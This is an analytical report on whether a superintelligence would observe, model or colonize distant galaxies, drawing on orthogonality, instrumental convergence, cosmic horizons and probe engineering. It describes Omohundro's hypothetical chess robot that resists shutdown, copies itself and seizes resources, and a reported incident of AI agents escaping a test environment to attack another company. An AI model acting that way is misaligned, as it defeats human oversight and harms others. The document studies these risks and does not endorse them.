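# Why a superintelligence would or would not take an interest in distant regions of the universe

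## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Philosophers, astronomers and AI researchers have asked whether such an agent would study remote galaxies, send machines to settle them, or ignore them. For AI researchers, this is part of the larger problem of predicting what a very capable machine would want. The question also matters to astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because if older civilizations elsewhere built such machines, the machines' interests would affect whether there is anything for telescopes to find.

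Published answers differ widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects a great many possible superintelligences to expand in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light, since matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that a civilization could learn most by sending probes through the entire Galaxy. The astronomer Robin Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, doubts that anyone would explore that far, because explorers would soon stop finding much that was new. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) takes a position between these, arguing that a rational AI might reject grand crewed expeditions but still approve quiet outposts around other stars as insurance against disaster at home.

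Some of this disagreement is about physics and resources, but a good deal of it is about motive, and writers tend to assume motives they know from people. Corbet's explorers give up out of boredom and fear of what their own probes might become. Ellery's civilizations explore for knowledge, for survival, and out of suspicion of their neighbours. Evolved creatures might well have such feelings, but it is much less clear that a machine would. Bostrom borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depended on the mind looking at her. The same mistake is easy to make with galaxies, which are interesting only to a mind that has some reason to be interested in them. The inquiry therefore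 has to begin with goals.

### Superintelligence and goals

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, similarly defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in almost all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it is conscious and what it is made of, which could be networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual could, they are not intellects and do worse than a single human brain in many fields.

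That definition includes scientific creativity as an ability, so an agent could be the best astronomer ever and have no wish to do astronomy. Bostrom makes this explicit in his 2012 paper, where he uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, whatever those ends are.

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives the example of money, which people want for what they can buy with it. An agent might want to know what is in a distant galaxy for its own sake, or because a dangerous rival could be living there. In the second case, it would lose interest if it learned that the galaxy was empty or found an easier way to protect itself. Both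 kinds of agent might observe the same galaxy for a very long time, so their behavior might not show which kind of goal they have.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. If he is right, an agent would not necessarily be curious about the universe just because it was sufficiently intelligent. A superintelligence's only final goal could conceivably be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

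The main support for the thesis is that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. Bostrom also cites David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, though he does not think the thesis depends on Hume being right. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. An agent that cared about everything within one light-year of its birthplace and nothing beyond would be no stranger than this man.

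Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which agents are possible. It does not imply that every goal is equally likely, or that engineers would find it easy to install the one they wanted. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues similarly that training a system to be very good at reasoning from means to ends does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. Bostrom includes scientific curiosity among the traits that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would have.

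Bostrom describes three ways in which prediction is still possible. If designers can reliably build a goal into a system, one can expect the system to pursue that goal. If engineers copy a mind from a human brain, the copy may inherit human motives. And some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that one can expect an agent to pursue them even if one doesn't know its final goal.

Critics have attacked the thesis from two sides. Some argue that good reasoning brings good values. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon hold that an agent that can reconsider its goals would see that making endless paperclips (Bostrom's stock example of a pointless goal) is not worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that the capacities to respond to facts and to moral considerations may develop together. In the full paper, Dung replies that understanding morality and being moved by it are different things.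 A paperclip maker might write excellent ethics papers and be able to revise its goals, yet have no motive to revise them, since that would mean fewer paperclips. This reply seems right, though limited. Even if the moral objection succeeded, it would not settle much about interest in distant regions, because a superintelligence that was bound to be moral would still need to work out whether morality requires anyone to look at, or live in, other galaxies.

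Dung says the thesis could fail if someone showed that an agent needs certain final goals to acquire certain abilities. He leaves open whether a superintelligence's very broad skills could be trained with just any reward. Curiosity seems the most plausible candidate for a necessary goal. If no system could learn to handle a wide range of problems without a lasting desire to explore, then intelligence would come with some taste for novelty. Nobody has shown this, and a taste for novelty that helped a system learn might not remain a final goal afterward.

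The other, more recent attack comes from Heylighen (2026), who argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real intelligence can separate knowledge from values. An agent acting in the open world faces more possible actions and side effects than any physical computer could list. Animals cope because evolution has given them many built-in preferences that rule out most options before any reasoning starts. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, cope because they absorb human values along with human writing. On this view, an agent with a single goal and no such preferences or values would have too many possibilities to consider, so a superintelligent paperclip maker could never start pursuing its goal.

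Heylighen is surely right that a capable agent needs ways to ignore most of what it could do, but these need not be final goals. A chess program whose only objective is to win still drops most lines of play without following them to the end, and an agent with one final goal could likewise have millions of learned shortcuts. The human values an agent absorbs also do not always screen out outrageous steps, although Heylighen expects them to. In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills, hundreds of AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

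His argument has more force as a forecast of what developers will build. When Bostrom wrote about inherited motives, he was thinking of copied brains, but a superintelligence descended from systems trained on human text might inherit some motives too, perhaps including an interest in the stars, since people have written a great deal about them. So the thesis leaves curiosity as one possibility among many, and how likely it is depends on how the agent came about.

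### Three kinds of interest

"Taking an interest" in a distant region can mean at least three things. Observing it means collecting light, radio waves or other evidence from it. Modelling it means building a description or simulation of it and using that to work out what the region contains or how it will develop. Occupying it means using its matter and energy, or holding the region so that nobody else can use them.

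An agent may have any one of these interests without the others. Human astronomers observe galaxies they have no hope of reaching. To learn how galaxies form in general, cosmologists model galaxies that match no actual one. And an occupier may care very little about the place it occupies. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) expects that colonists with full control over the atomic structure of matter would mainly want a site's atoms, its negentropy (roughly, the usable order from which a machine can draw work), and a convenient location. Such colonists would need to know what resources the site held, but not its natural history.

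A civilization can send a machine to a region without occupying it. The explorers Corbet considers would launch probes only to collect data, since he thinks that bringing physical objects home would hardly be worthwhile. A strong interest in observing a region can even be a reason not to occupy it. Hanson discusses the possibility that a civilization would leave some regions untouched as "nature preserves" because they generate information that an occupier would destroy by rearranging them, though he doubts that anyone would keep most of the universe in that state.

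### Detailed structure and general facts

Two galaxies could have the same mass, age and chemical make-up, and obey the same laws of physics, without any planet in one being a copy of a planet in the other. In both galaxies, small red stars (type M) might outnumber stars like the Sun by about ten to one, the ratio Corbet gives for our own Galaxy. An agent could use the laws and these averages to estimate how much titanium either galaxy holds, but it could not work out which planets have oceans, or what their inhabitants, if there are any, did last century.

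The laws and averages are general facts. The particular stars, planets, beings and histories of a region are its detailed structure. For example, we can't tell from a star's type alone whether it has a planet in its habitable zone, the band of orbits where liquid water could exist on a planet's surface. Proxima Centauri and Barnard's Star are both M stars near the Sun. Proxima has a planet in its habitable zone. Barnard's Star has at least four planets, but none lies in that zone.

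Part of the dispute between Corbet and Ellery depends on whether they mean general or particular facts. Corbet writes that direct visits to many thousands of M stars would probably yield little new scientific information. This is well founded for general facts, because a modest sample is usually enough to estimate an average. Ellery has in mind a systematic and exhaustive search, which makes most sense for someone who counts each particular fact as a gain, since even the ten-thousandth M star has planets that nobody has catalogued, however ordinary they turn out to be.

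### Four test agents

Motives are easier to compare when everything else stays fixed, so this report uses four imagined superintelligent agents that differ only in their final goals.

The cube-maker is an agent that wants as many titanium cubes as possible. All cubes are the same size, and each counts equally wherever and whenever the agent makes it. The agent is similar to Bostrom's paperclip maker, and nobody would assume that it finds space fascinating.

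The knowledge-seeker wants to know as much as possible, for its own sake. "As much as possible" is ambiguous, since one such agent might value general laws most and another every detail of every planet. The knowledge also need not be about the physical universe. Bostrom's calculator of pi wants, in a sense, to find something out, but it has no more use for astronomy than the cube-maker does.

The guardian wants the inhabitants of one planet to flourish, and it cares about events elsewhere only insofar as they affect those inhabitants. Bostrom argues that a similar agent, which cares only about a small volume of space such as its home planet, could still find uses for resources outside it.

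The discounter is identical to the cube-maker except that it values cubes made in each later year 1% less than those made the year before. A cube made *t* years from now therefore counts for 0.99^*t* of a cube made today. One made in 69 years counts for about half as much as one made now, and one made in a thousand years counts for less than a twenty-thousandth. Since the two agents differ only in this way, any difference in what they do must come from the discounter's impatience.

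Unless stated otherwise, each agent has no rivals of comparable power and keeps its final goal over time. The second assumption is plausible because, as Bostrom points out, an agent usually has a reason to keep its present goals, since a future self with other goals would do less to achieve them. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its goals to win the trust of a trading partner.

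### Self-replicating probes and the Great Filter

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds on arrival. Writers also call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed a theory of self-reproducing machines. The probe would reach a star system, mine asteroids or moons, build a factory and then more probes, and send those to other stars. Nobody has built one. The idea is attractive because the number of probes grows exponentially. If every probe builds two successors, the thirty-seventh generation has about 137 billion members, more than one for each star in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. An agent could use such probes to observe a region, occupy it, or do both in turn.

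The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes dead matter very unlikely to lead to a lasting, expanding civilization. He inferred that such a filter exists because the universe looks dead. He listed nine steps on the path from dead matter to such a civilization, without claiming the list was complete: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and finally an explosion of colonies. The filter may be one step or several. Hanson's later summary, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021), describes the end of the path as a civilization "big and visible on astronomical scales". The earlier wording suits the study of motives better, because an agent might have reasons to spread without being seen.

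## What can be seen and what can be reached

An agent that starts from Earth can never reach most of the galaxies it can see, however well its probes work. The space between galaxies is expanding, and according to the standard model of cosmology, the expansion is speeding up because of dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills all of space. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how this limits what a civilization could ever observe or affect.

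### Two horizons

Gravity holds galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, so they do not grow as space expands, but the gaps between clusters do. In the long run, these gaps will double every 12 billion years. Ord measures distances as they are today, as if every galaxy were marked on a fixed map. As the gaps widen, a light signal covers less and less of this map, until it travels only half as far across it in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. These shrinking distances add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2, so the signal will never reach some galaxies. The total distance on the map is c∫dt/a(t), where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space compared with today. The integral has a finite limit because a(t) eventually grows exponentially.

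A signal that leaves Earth now can reach only galaxies that are currently within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years and contains about 400 billion galaxies. It is larger because light that set out soon after the Big Bang crossed regions of space that have since expanded greatly. So we could affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. *Future and Origin of our Universe* notes that we could not even tell intelligent beings in the others that we exist.

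Both boundaries move, so each year about 25 more galaxies come into view (strictly, the gas from which they will form) and about 3 pass permanently out of reach. That yearly loss is only about one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe. On Ord's figures, an agent that waited a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, one that waited 100 million years about 2%, and one that waited a billion years about 20%. Waiting a few thousand years would therefore be worthwhile if it made the agent's probes even slightly faster or more reliable.

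The universe probably continues in much the same way beyond both regions. Anyone who waits will eventually see parts of it up to 62.9 billion light years away, which is the furthest light can travel in the whole history of the universe, past and future, measured in today's distances. An observer who moves can see further in the direction of travel. From the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, about 2.5 billion galaxies would eventually come into view that nobody on Earth could ever see. An agent that travelled to the edge of the affectable universe and looked outward could in principle see things that are now up to 79.4 billion light years from Earth, but nothing further.

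All of these figures assume that the density of dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe its behavior with a number, w, which equals −1 if the density is constant. Ord reports that measurements put w within about 10% of −1. If w were somewhat above −1, the picture would stay roughly the same. If it were above −1/3, the expansion would stop accelerating and there would be no limit on the number of galaxies a traveller could reach. If it were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so an agent could not wait indefinitely.

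### The closing window for observation

A galaxy remains visible after it passes out of reach, because light that left it earlier is still on the way. That light arrives at an ever slower rate and with ever longer wavelengths. In *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy*, the astronomer Abraham Loeb compares this to watching something fall into a black hole, where the image seems to freeze at a certain age and then fades. He calculates that a galaxy at redshift 5, whose light now reaches us stretched to six times its original wavelength, will never appear older than about 6.4 billion years, so anyone who remains here will never learn what is happening there today.

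In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, Lawrence Krauss and Robert Scherrer (2007) predict that everything outside our Local Group of galaxies will have crossed the horizon in about 100 billion years. Light that left these galaxies earlier will keep stretching and become undetectable within the lifetime of the longest-lived stars. In Nagamine and Loeb's simulations, described in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, the only massive galaxy left in view is the one formed when the Milky Way and Andromeda merge. That merger is less certain than it once seemed. According to *The Influence of Hubble Expansion on the Future Merger* (2026), cosmic expansion could noticeably delay it or change the outcome if Andromeda is moving sideways faster than about 66 km per second. Astronomers still need better measurements of the two galaxies' masses and motions.

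Krauss and Scherrer also argue that astronomers born in that era could not discover that the universe is expanding. They would see no distant galaxies. The microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, would have stretched into radio waves too long to pass through the thin gas between the stars. Stars would have made so much helium that the share left over from the Big Bang would be hard to pick out. These astronomers would probably conclude, as many astronomers did around 1900, that they lived in a single galaxy surrounded by static, empty space.

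Loeb (2011), in *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars*, replies that astronomers would have another clue in the stars that escape our Galaxy. The Galaxy's center throws out such a star roughly once every 100,000 years. Once the star is more than about 7.5 million light years away, the cosmic acceleration is stronger than the pull of the galaxy behind it, so the star starts to speed up. By tracking enough of these stars, astronomers could measure dark energy and reconstruct the standard model of cosmology.

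The reply seems sound, but it applies only to general facts. A runaway star from our Galaxy carries no information about which planets orbited which stars in a galaxy that has disappeared from view. To learn such details, an agent has to collect that galaxy's light while it still arrives, or have a record from someone who did. Loeb mentions that future astronomers may have old cosmology textbooks, and a superintelligence that had existed since our time would be in an even better position.

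Storage is unlikely to limit how much a superintelligence can record about distant galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013) calculate that a diamond using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros could store 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. One gram could therefore hold roughly 15 gigabytes of data on each of 400 billion galaxies. Collecting that much information about each galaxy would be much harder than storing it.

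### Detail seen from home

A telescope can separate two points only if the angle between them is at least about 1.22 times the wavelength of the light divided by the width of the telescope. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away. By this report's own arithmetic, a kilometre at that distance spans an angle of 4.2 × 10^−20 radians, and a telescope would have to be about 14 billion km wide to resolve it in green light, with a wavelength of 500 nanometres. That is about 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and wider than the orbit of Neptune.

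Many small mirrors spread over that width could give the same resolution as a single mirror, if a machine combined their light precisely enough. But they would also have to collect enough light. Suppose a square kilometre of ground in Andromeda receives as much sunlight as the Earth does and reflects 30% of it. It would send out around 10^27 photons a second, scattered over half the sky. Each square metre here would receive an average of between 10^−19 and 10^−18 photons a second. Even at the upper end of that range, a one-square-metre mirror would take more than 30 billion years to collect one photon. Collecting one photon a second would require about 2 × 10^18 square metres of mirror, roughly the area of the Sun's disk.

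A superintelligence with the resources of a whole solar system might manage that, so it could perhaps map continents on planets in Andromeda. But seeing something a metre across would require an array about 1.5 light years wide and a million times the mirror area for each photon, which is about forty times the area of a complete shell around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

A planet like ours also travels about 30 km along its orbit every second, so the telescope has to add up photons from a moving patch of ground. It can do this over many years for a mountain range, but an animal or a vehicle will move away before enough photons arrive to show that it was there. No telescope, however large, can show what is under a roof or deep in an ocean if no light from it gets out.

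The problem is already severe for the planets of nearby stars. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, surveyed every conventional method for taking a resolved picture of a planet like ours and found that all of them fall short of the necessary sharpness and light by a factor of 100 to 100,000. He recommends using the Sun as a lens instead. Its gravity bends passing light toward a focus that begins about 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and a spacecraft there would see a distant source brightened about ten billion times. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026) lists two further obstacles, contrast and the difficulty of reconstructing an image from the data.

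The solar lens could not resolve details a kilometre across in Andromeda. The light it gathers passes around the edge of the Sun, so the lens is effectively 1.4 million km wide, about ten thousand times too narrow for that task. At Andromeda's distance, it would blur together anything less than about 10,000 km apart, most of the width of the Earth. Turyshev notes that a platform within about a tenth of the Earth-Sun distance of its target could, in principle, overcome the limits on both sharpness and light, though he considers such a mission far beyond present technology. An agent could estimate averages for other galaxies from home and perhaps map them, but it could get a good deal of the detail it might want only by going there.

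### The price of going

Armstrong and Sandberg mainly examine how few resources a civilization would need to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. They consider only machines that seem compatible with known physics. Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power automated mines. The mines supply metal for more solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam back energy for more mining. Each round of construction speeds up the next, so the machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud that captures much of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the Sun's power reaches the probe launchers in usable form.

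The launchers stay behind, which saves a great deal of fuel because each probe needs only enough to stop at its destination. They could be coilguns, which accelerate an object with a row of magnetic coils, or lasers that push the probes. Each probe flies directly to its target galaxy instead of hopping from one galaxy to the next, and reaching a distant galaxy takes no more launch energy than reaching a near one.

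Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator, the self-copying part of the probe that has to arrive, a mass of 30 grams. They compare four ways of slowing it down, as follows (with distances converted to light years):

| Braking method | Mass at launch | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance | Galaxies in range | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
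| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The last version relies on the expansion of space, which gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes, so this version suits only the most distant targets. This slowing is also why the fission probes reach only 4 billion light years. Ord calculates that a craft would get twice as far if it kept up half the speed of light by stopping to accelerate again. Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies.

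For each galaxy in the fission plan, the swarm would need to work for about 15 millionths of a second. That would still take as much energy as humanity uses in about five years, at Ord's figure of 12 trillion watts, so the plan is a small undertaking only for an agent that already has a swarm. The same is true of a telescope able to map continents in Andromeda. Any agent that could build the telescope could probably send the probes.

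Deceleration is one of the weaker parts of the plan. A braking rocket loses a speed of Δv = c tanh((I/c) ln(m₀/m₁)), where I is the specific impulse (in effect the exhaust speed) and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. The starting mass therefore grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. A fission rocket would need a starting mass of about 31 tonnes to stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, and more than the mass of Jupiter to stop it from 99%.

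Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the fission process reaches 90% of its theoretical efficiency, which they concede may be their least conservative assumption. At 50%, the starting mass would be about a hundred times greater. A uranium chain reaction also needs kilograms of fuel, so the rocket would stop working before it shrank to 30 grams. But a hundredfold increase in mass would raise the launch time only from half an hour to between two and three days. A 100-kilogram replicator at the original efficiency would take about 70 days. Other ways of braking, such as a magnetic sail that drags against the target galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid these problems.

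Dust could be a bigger problem for the plan. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. For one probe to get through, an agent must send exp(dAρ) probes, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg get about 31 for the furthest galaxies and assume 40 to be safe. With ten times as much dust, those galaxies would require hundreds of trillions of probes, but by the same formula 40 would still be enough for any galaxy within a billion light years. Their warning that even leaving the Local Group would be problematic in that case therefore seems too pessimistic.

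Armstrong and Sandberg, however, seem too optimistic in assuming that the probe has a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 5-kilogram probe as dense as water would then be a needle 50 metres long, and 35 tonnes of uranium would make a rod about 18 km long. A more practical shape would meet far more dust, and the chance of avoiding a collision falls exponentially as the cross-section grows. The plan would then depend on shielding, which they mention but leave out of the calculation.

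The hardest assumption to check is reliable replication. The 30-gram figure for the replicator rests on an analogy with living things, since an acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into an oak that produces more acorns. But the replicator would have to start from a bare asteroid rather than soil, after up to billions of years in the cold. As a cautious alternative, Armstrong and Sandberg use a 500-tonne design, published by the engineer Robert Freitas in 1980, that takes 500 years to copy itself. With that payload, collecting the launch energy would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the method of braking.

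That is still very little on a cosmic timescale, so mass alone does not rule out the plan, but poor reliability might. Sending forty probes protects against chance collisions with dust, but not against a flaw in a shared component that makes it fail after a billion years. A full test of that component would take at least a billion years. A superintelligence might predict the component's aging well enough from theory, but whether it could do so for a complete self-copying factory is an open question.

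### The wait for a report

A probe travelling to Andromeda at half the speed of light would take 5 million years to arrive, and its first report would take another 2.5 million years to come back. At 99% of the speed of light, the total wait would be just over 5 million years. A faster probe could not bring the wait below 5 million years, because the probe and its signal must each travel 2.5 million light-years and neither can exceed the speed of light.

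The probe's report from Andromeda would be more detailed than a telescope image but no more recent, because both travel at the speed of light and take 2.5 million years to get here. If the probe found something unexpected and asked for instructions, it would wait 5 million years for an answer, so in practice it would have to decide for itself what to do.

A probe sent to the most distant reachable targets can never report back. Ord points out that a traveller at the speed of light can return home, or send a signal home, only from within half the radius of the affectable universe. That region extends 8.2 billion light years and contains about 2 billion galaxies. The limit is tighter for slower probes. A probe that travels a distance d at a steady half of light speed uses as much of the available range as light would in travelling 2d, and its signal home uses another d. The total, 3d, cannot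 exceed 16.5 billion light years, so d can be at most 5.5 billion, which leaves roughly 700 million galaxies within range.

So even with perfect probes, an agent could never hear back from about nine-tenths of the galaxies it could reach. This would not reduce the cube-maker's output, since its probes could make cubes without reporting back. But a knowledge-seeker that wanted to gather everything it learned in a single archive at home would get nothing from those galaxies beyond what its telescopes had already picked up.

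## Distant regions as resources

A superintelligence whose only goal was to make cubes would have no curiosity about other galaxies, but it would probably want them anyway for the matter it could turn into cubes. Writers on AI often give this kind of reason for expecting a superintelligence to spread through space. They argue that more matter and energy would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, that nearly all the matter and energy within reach is far from home, and that a superintelligence could collect it using relatively few resources. If they are right, most superintelligences would expand, whatever their final goals.

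### The resource argument

The claim about goals goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He predicts that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One is to acquire resources, which he lists in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) as space, time, free energy and matter. His example is a robot that wants only to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, it would try to avoid being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, he writes that the robot would want to find any other resources, wherever they were, and use them for chess.

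Most of the resources a superintelligence could reach are far from Earth. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in our Galaxy, and probes leaving now could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. Even if those galaxies averaged only a billion stars each, the solar system would contain less than one part in 10^19 of the matter within reach.

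TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech in which Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AIs would realize that most resources are in space. He said they would cover the entire Galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling by radio at the speed of light. A program can travel by radio only to a place that already has a receiver and a computer, so slower machines would have to go first. His schedule could still hold, because the Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across and machines moving at half the speed of light would cross it in about 200,000 years.

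Bostrom considers the objection that people accumulate wealth partly for status, so a superintelligence with nobody to impress might stop once it had enough computers to run its own mind. He replies that advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, new lives, backup systems and defenses, and that such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Obtaining distant resources would also take little effort, because an agent would only have to build and launch one successful self-replicating probe.

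Few would dispute where the resources are, and the effort needed to obtain them depends mainly on whether probes can copy themselves reliably after a very long journey. The claim about goals is more doubtful. Of the test agents, only the cube-maker fits it perfectly.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of *n* regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step, the agent takes an action in each region. An action can change the state of the region, and it can use up or produce resources, which go into a common pool that the agent can spend anywhere. The agent cares only about how things end up. It scores the final state of each region separately and adds the scores:

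U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + ... + Uₙ(sₙ)

It then chooses the plan with the highest total from all the plans that its resources allow.

The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan still takes something from such a region if the agent can gather resources there without permanently losing any that it needs elsewhere, and if those resources would let it do better in the other regions than it could without them. They call this kind of harvest a "cheap lunch". Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later return it. If the harvested resources have no use, stripping the region doesn't lower the agent's score, so some optimal plan strips it, but another may leave it untouched.

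Mild concern for the region might not protect it. Suppose the agent's scores for the best and worst states of the region differ by Δ. If the harvested resources would raise the agent's total score elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal plan still involves taking something from the region. To represent space travel, Benson-Tilsen and Soares make actions in a distant region ineffective until the agent has spent the resources needed to get there.

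The paper illustrates the result with a toy universe in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can "burn" a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which leaves that position permanently disordered, or it can spend a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its home region contains four 0s, and a distant region it doesn't care about contains another four bits. Using only its home region, the agent would have to burn two of the 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the distant bits instead, it can turn all four 0s at home into 1s.

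The agent would get four units of energy whether the distant string read 0110 or 1001. Similarly, an agent that wants a region for its resources cares about how much usable matter is there and hardly at all about its detailed structure, as Hanson expects of his colonists. The cube-maker would also want to know where a galaxy's titanium was concentrated and whether anything there might damage the mining equipment, but its probes could find that out on arrival. The knowledge-seeker, however, might hesitate to take a planet apart, because the difference Δ could be very large for it.

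The model fits galaxies poorly because it assumes that resources gathered in one region are available in every other region at the next time step, and that the agent does not mind how long its plan takes. This matters little for the cube-maker, which is not indifferent to Andromeda because it can make cubes there and leave them there. The guardian is indifferent to the state of Andromeda, so the galaxy's matter is useful to it only if it can help the home planet. Anything a probe sent back would arrive at least 5 million years after the probe left. The theorem makes clear that the case for the guardian depends on whether such late deliveries would help, but it does not show that they would.

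Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications in their model. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real machine could do, and the model can include rivals only if the agent has some way to predict what they will do. They also make a good point against the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They reply that a machine could take the resources elsewhere and Earth's as well. It would spare Earth only if it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources. The same reply works against anyone who expects the cube-maker to stop at one galaxy.

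### Goals that one planet could satisfy

Bostrom argues that an agent like the guardian, which wants the inhabitants of one planet to flourish, would gather resources from far away even though its goal does not obviously require 20 billion galaxies. It could use them to build computers that worked out better ways of running the home planet, and to build ever stronger defenses around it. His extreme example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly or that every paperclip met the specifications, so it could keep acquiring resources to recheck, provided that doing so had no relevant downside and no other action was more useful.

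Suppose a superintelligence that guards its home planet could reduce its chance of failure to one in a million using only its own solar system. Resources from the rest of the universe could then lower that chance by at most one in a million. If launching self-replicating probes carried a greater risk than that of harming the home planet, perhaps because a faulty copy might come back, the guardian would do better not to launch them. The energy needed for the launch would hardly affect the decision. Bostrom shows that a bounded goal does not rule out expansion, but whether an agent with such a goal should expand depends on how these very small risks compare.

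The guardian's goal may also be less bounded than it looks, because it is limited in space but not necessarily in time. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, and nearly all of its light will miss the Earth. If the guardian could take the Sun apart and burn its fuel only as the planet needed it, the same energy would last about 10^19 years. A guardian content with that would need no other star, but one that counted every additional year of flourishing equally would, like the cube-maker, always want more fuel. It would still have to bring the fuel home or move the planet to it.

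Designers might try to avoid the problem by building an agent that stops when the result is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Such an agent would accept any plan with, say, a 99% chance of success, so it would have no need to expand or to check its paperclips forever. But it could still choose a plan that involves expansion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one sure way to reach the threshold would be to build a second powerful agent that did not stop.

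### Impatience

Suppose a superintelligence wants to make as many cubes as possible but discounts the value of future cubes by 1% a year. It could not make any in Andromeda for at least 2.5 million years, so it would multiply their value by roughly e^−25,000, which is a decimal point followed by almost 11,000 zeros and then a 1. The reachable universe does not contain enough matter to make up for that discount.

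A galaxy of N stars that an agent can start using after *t* years is worth more than one star today only if the annual discount rate is below (ln N)/t. For a galaxy of 10^12 stars at Andromeda's distance, this limit is about 0.0011% a year, so only an agent that barely discounts the future would give up a star to reach it. If the agent had to give up only a kilogram of matter, about 10^30 times less than a star, the limit would rise only to about 0.004% a year.

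Bostrom nevertheless argues that discounting would never halt expansion. A probe launched 100 million years from now has a tiny present value, but the agent would discount the resources needed to launch it by the same factor. He is right that the launch date makes no difference to whether the probe is worth launching. The delay between launch and payoff still matters, though, and he mentions it only as a constant factor. This factor is modest for neighbouring stars. Proxima Centauri is just over four light years away, so a probe moving at half the speed of light would arrive in less than nine years, and a cube made then would be worth over 90% of a cube made at launch. Even if the probe took 500 years to copy itself, the value of a whole star would easily exceed that of the resources used for the launch.

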